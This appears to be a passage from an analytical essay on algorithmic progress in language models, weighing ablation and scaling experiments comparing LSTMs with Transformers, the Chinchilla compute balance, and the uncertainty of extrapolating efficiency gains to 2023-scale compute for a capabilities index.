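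These gains don't multiply when the changes are combined. Multiplying the separately measured gains for four changes gives a factor of 3.55, but reversing all four together made a measured difference of only 1.33. From an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. One possible reason is that changing one part of a modern design creates mismatches that the complete older design didn't have. The size of the shortfall also depends on the method, since comparing individual training curves instead of fitted trends gives 2.7 for the four changes, much closer to 3.55.

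A 7.9-fold gain is far smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 regression study implies for 2012 to 2023. The researchers therefore trained LSTMs and Transformers at eight sizes each to see whether the gap between them grew with scale. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 11 million. The gain was 7.9-fold at around 10¹⁵ FLOP, where the models still predicted text very poorly. It was 29-fold at a stricter loss threshold, reached at roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. But the gap between the modern Transformer and one with the older parts stayed about the same as they grew.

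The compute saved by a second change also depends on scale, but for a different reason. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to make models larger. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed with their Chinchilla model that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate. Under the 2020 advice, models become increasingly too large for their training data as compute grows, so switching to the 2022 advice saves more in larger runs. The paper derives this saving mathematically rather than measuring it in training runs, and finds that it stays below tenfold from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP.

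These two changes account for most of the estimated progress because their benefits grow with compute, while those of the other changes stay fixed. The first version of the paper estimated a total gain of almost 7,000-fold at 2023 levels of compute, multiplying about 725 for the switch to Transformers, 3.7 for better balance and 2.6 for everything else. At 2 × 10²³ FLOP, its estimate was above 20,000-fold. The revised version estimates 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

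### How far to trust five orders of magnitude

The experiments ended several orders of magnitude below the compute of a large 2023 model, so extrapolating to that scale magnifies measurement errors. If the gain rises from 7.9 at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 29 at 3 × 10¹⁶, it grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. Extending that trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gives a rough estimate of 4,000-fold. The estimate would be about 1,400-fold if the second measurement were 20% lower and about 10,000-fold if it were 20% higher.

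The paper's own sensitivity analysis gives a similarly wide range, from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, or from 17-fold to 2.2 million-fold if the trend is anchored differently. The 3,360-fold figure is therefore a rough central estimate, although the experiments give better evidence that the gap grows over the range they covered.

Tuning may also explain part of the gap between LSTMs and Transformers, since developers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs. In one test, turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, cut an LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Other untried settings might narrow the gap, and the researchers acknowledge that better settings could change even the apparent scaling trend.

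I think the evidence that Transformers improve faster than LSTMs with scale is good, because a separate study of speech models found the same pattern. The evidence for any particular gain at 10²² FLOP or above is weak. Cunningham and colleagues treat the paper as conclusive evidence against the usual model, in which capability depends on algorithm quality multiplied by training compute. They sketch an extreme alternative where better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them, so a sudden leap in algorithms would bring little benefit until developers had built up that compute. Small experiments on one architectural change make this alternative worth considering, but they can't show that future algorithms will behave the same way.

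### What the experiments imply for the index

The experimental total, 2.1× a year, is compatible with the sixfold estimate from capability scores because it covers an earlier period, measures loss, and leaves out post-training and better data. The 2024 regression is a fairer comparison because it covers the same years and also uses next-token prediction. Its 22,000-fold gain is 6.5 times the experimental total, but over 11 years that is a difference of about 1.2× a year. Given the size of the extrapolation, the two agree reasonably well. This supports the rough scale of past progress but doesn't test the ECI's k.

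The choice of reference model also affects the rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes a hypothetical series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, all with the same recipe. Their efficiency advantage grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twofold relative to an ordinary Transformer. The growth relative to the LSTM comes entirely from using more compute.

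The index conversion usually uses a Llama model as its reference. That model is already a Transformer, so the baseline includes the largest source of progress in the experiments. LLaMA also had the newer normalisation, optimiser, position encoding and SwiGLU from the ablation table. According to the studies the paper reviews, mixture-of-experts designs add perhaps a factor of two.

These architectural changes leave much of DeepSeek-V3's roughly 30-fold gain over LLaMA unexplained. Better data or post-training could account for some of the rest. In a study that the paper cites, most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, but the developers of one carefully filtered dataset claimed a tenfold gain. The remainder could also come from scores inflated by benchmark-focused training, or from a k that is still wrong.

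A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. A research group could train the DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA architectures at several sizes on the same data, then repeat the runs with newer data. If architecture and data together produced a gain of about 30-fold at matched benchmark scores, that would be strong evidence for the conversion. If the gain were only fivefold, the group could add post-training. Any remaining gap would suggest an error in the scores or k, or a bend in the reference line.
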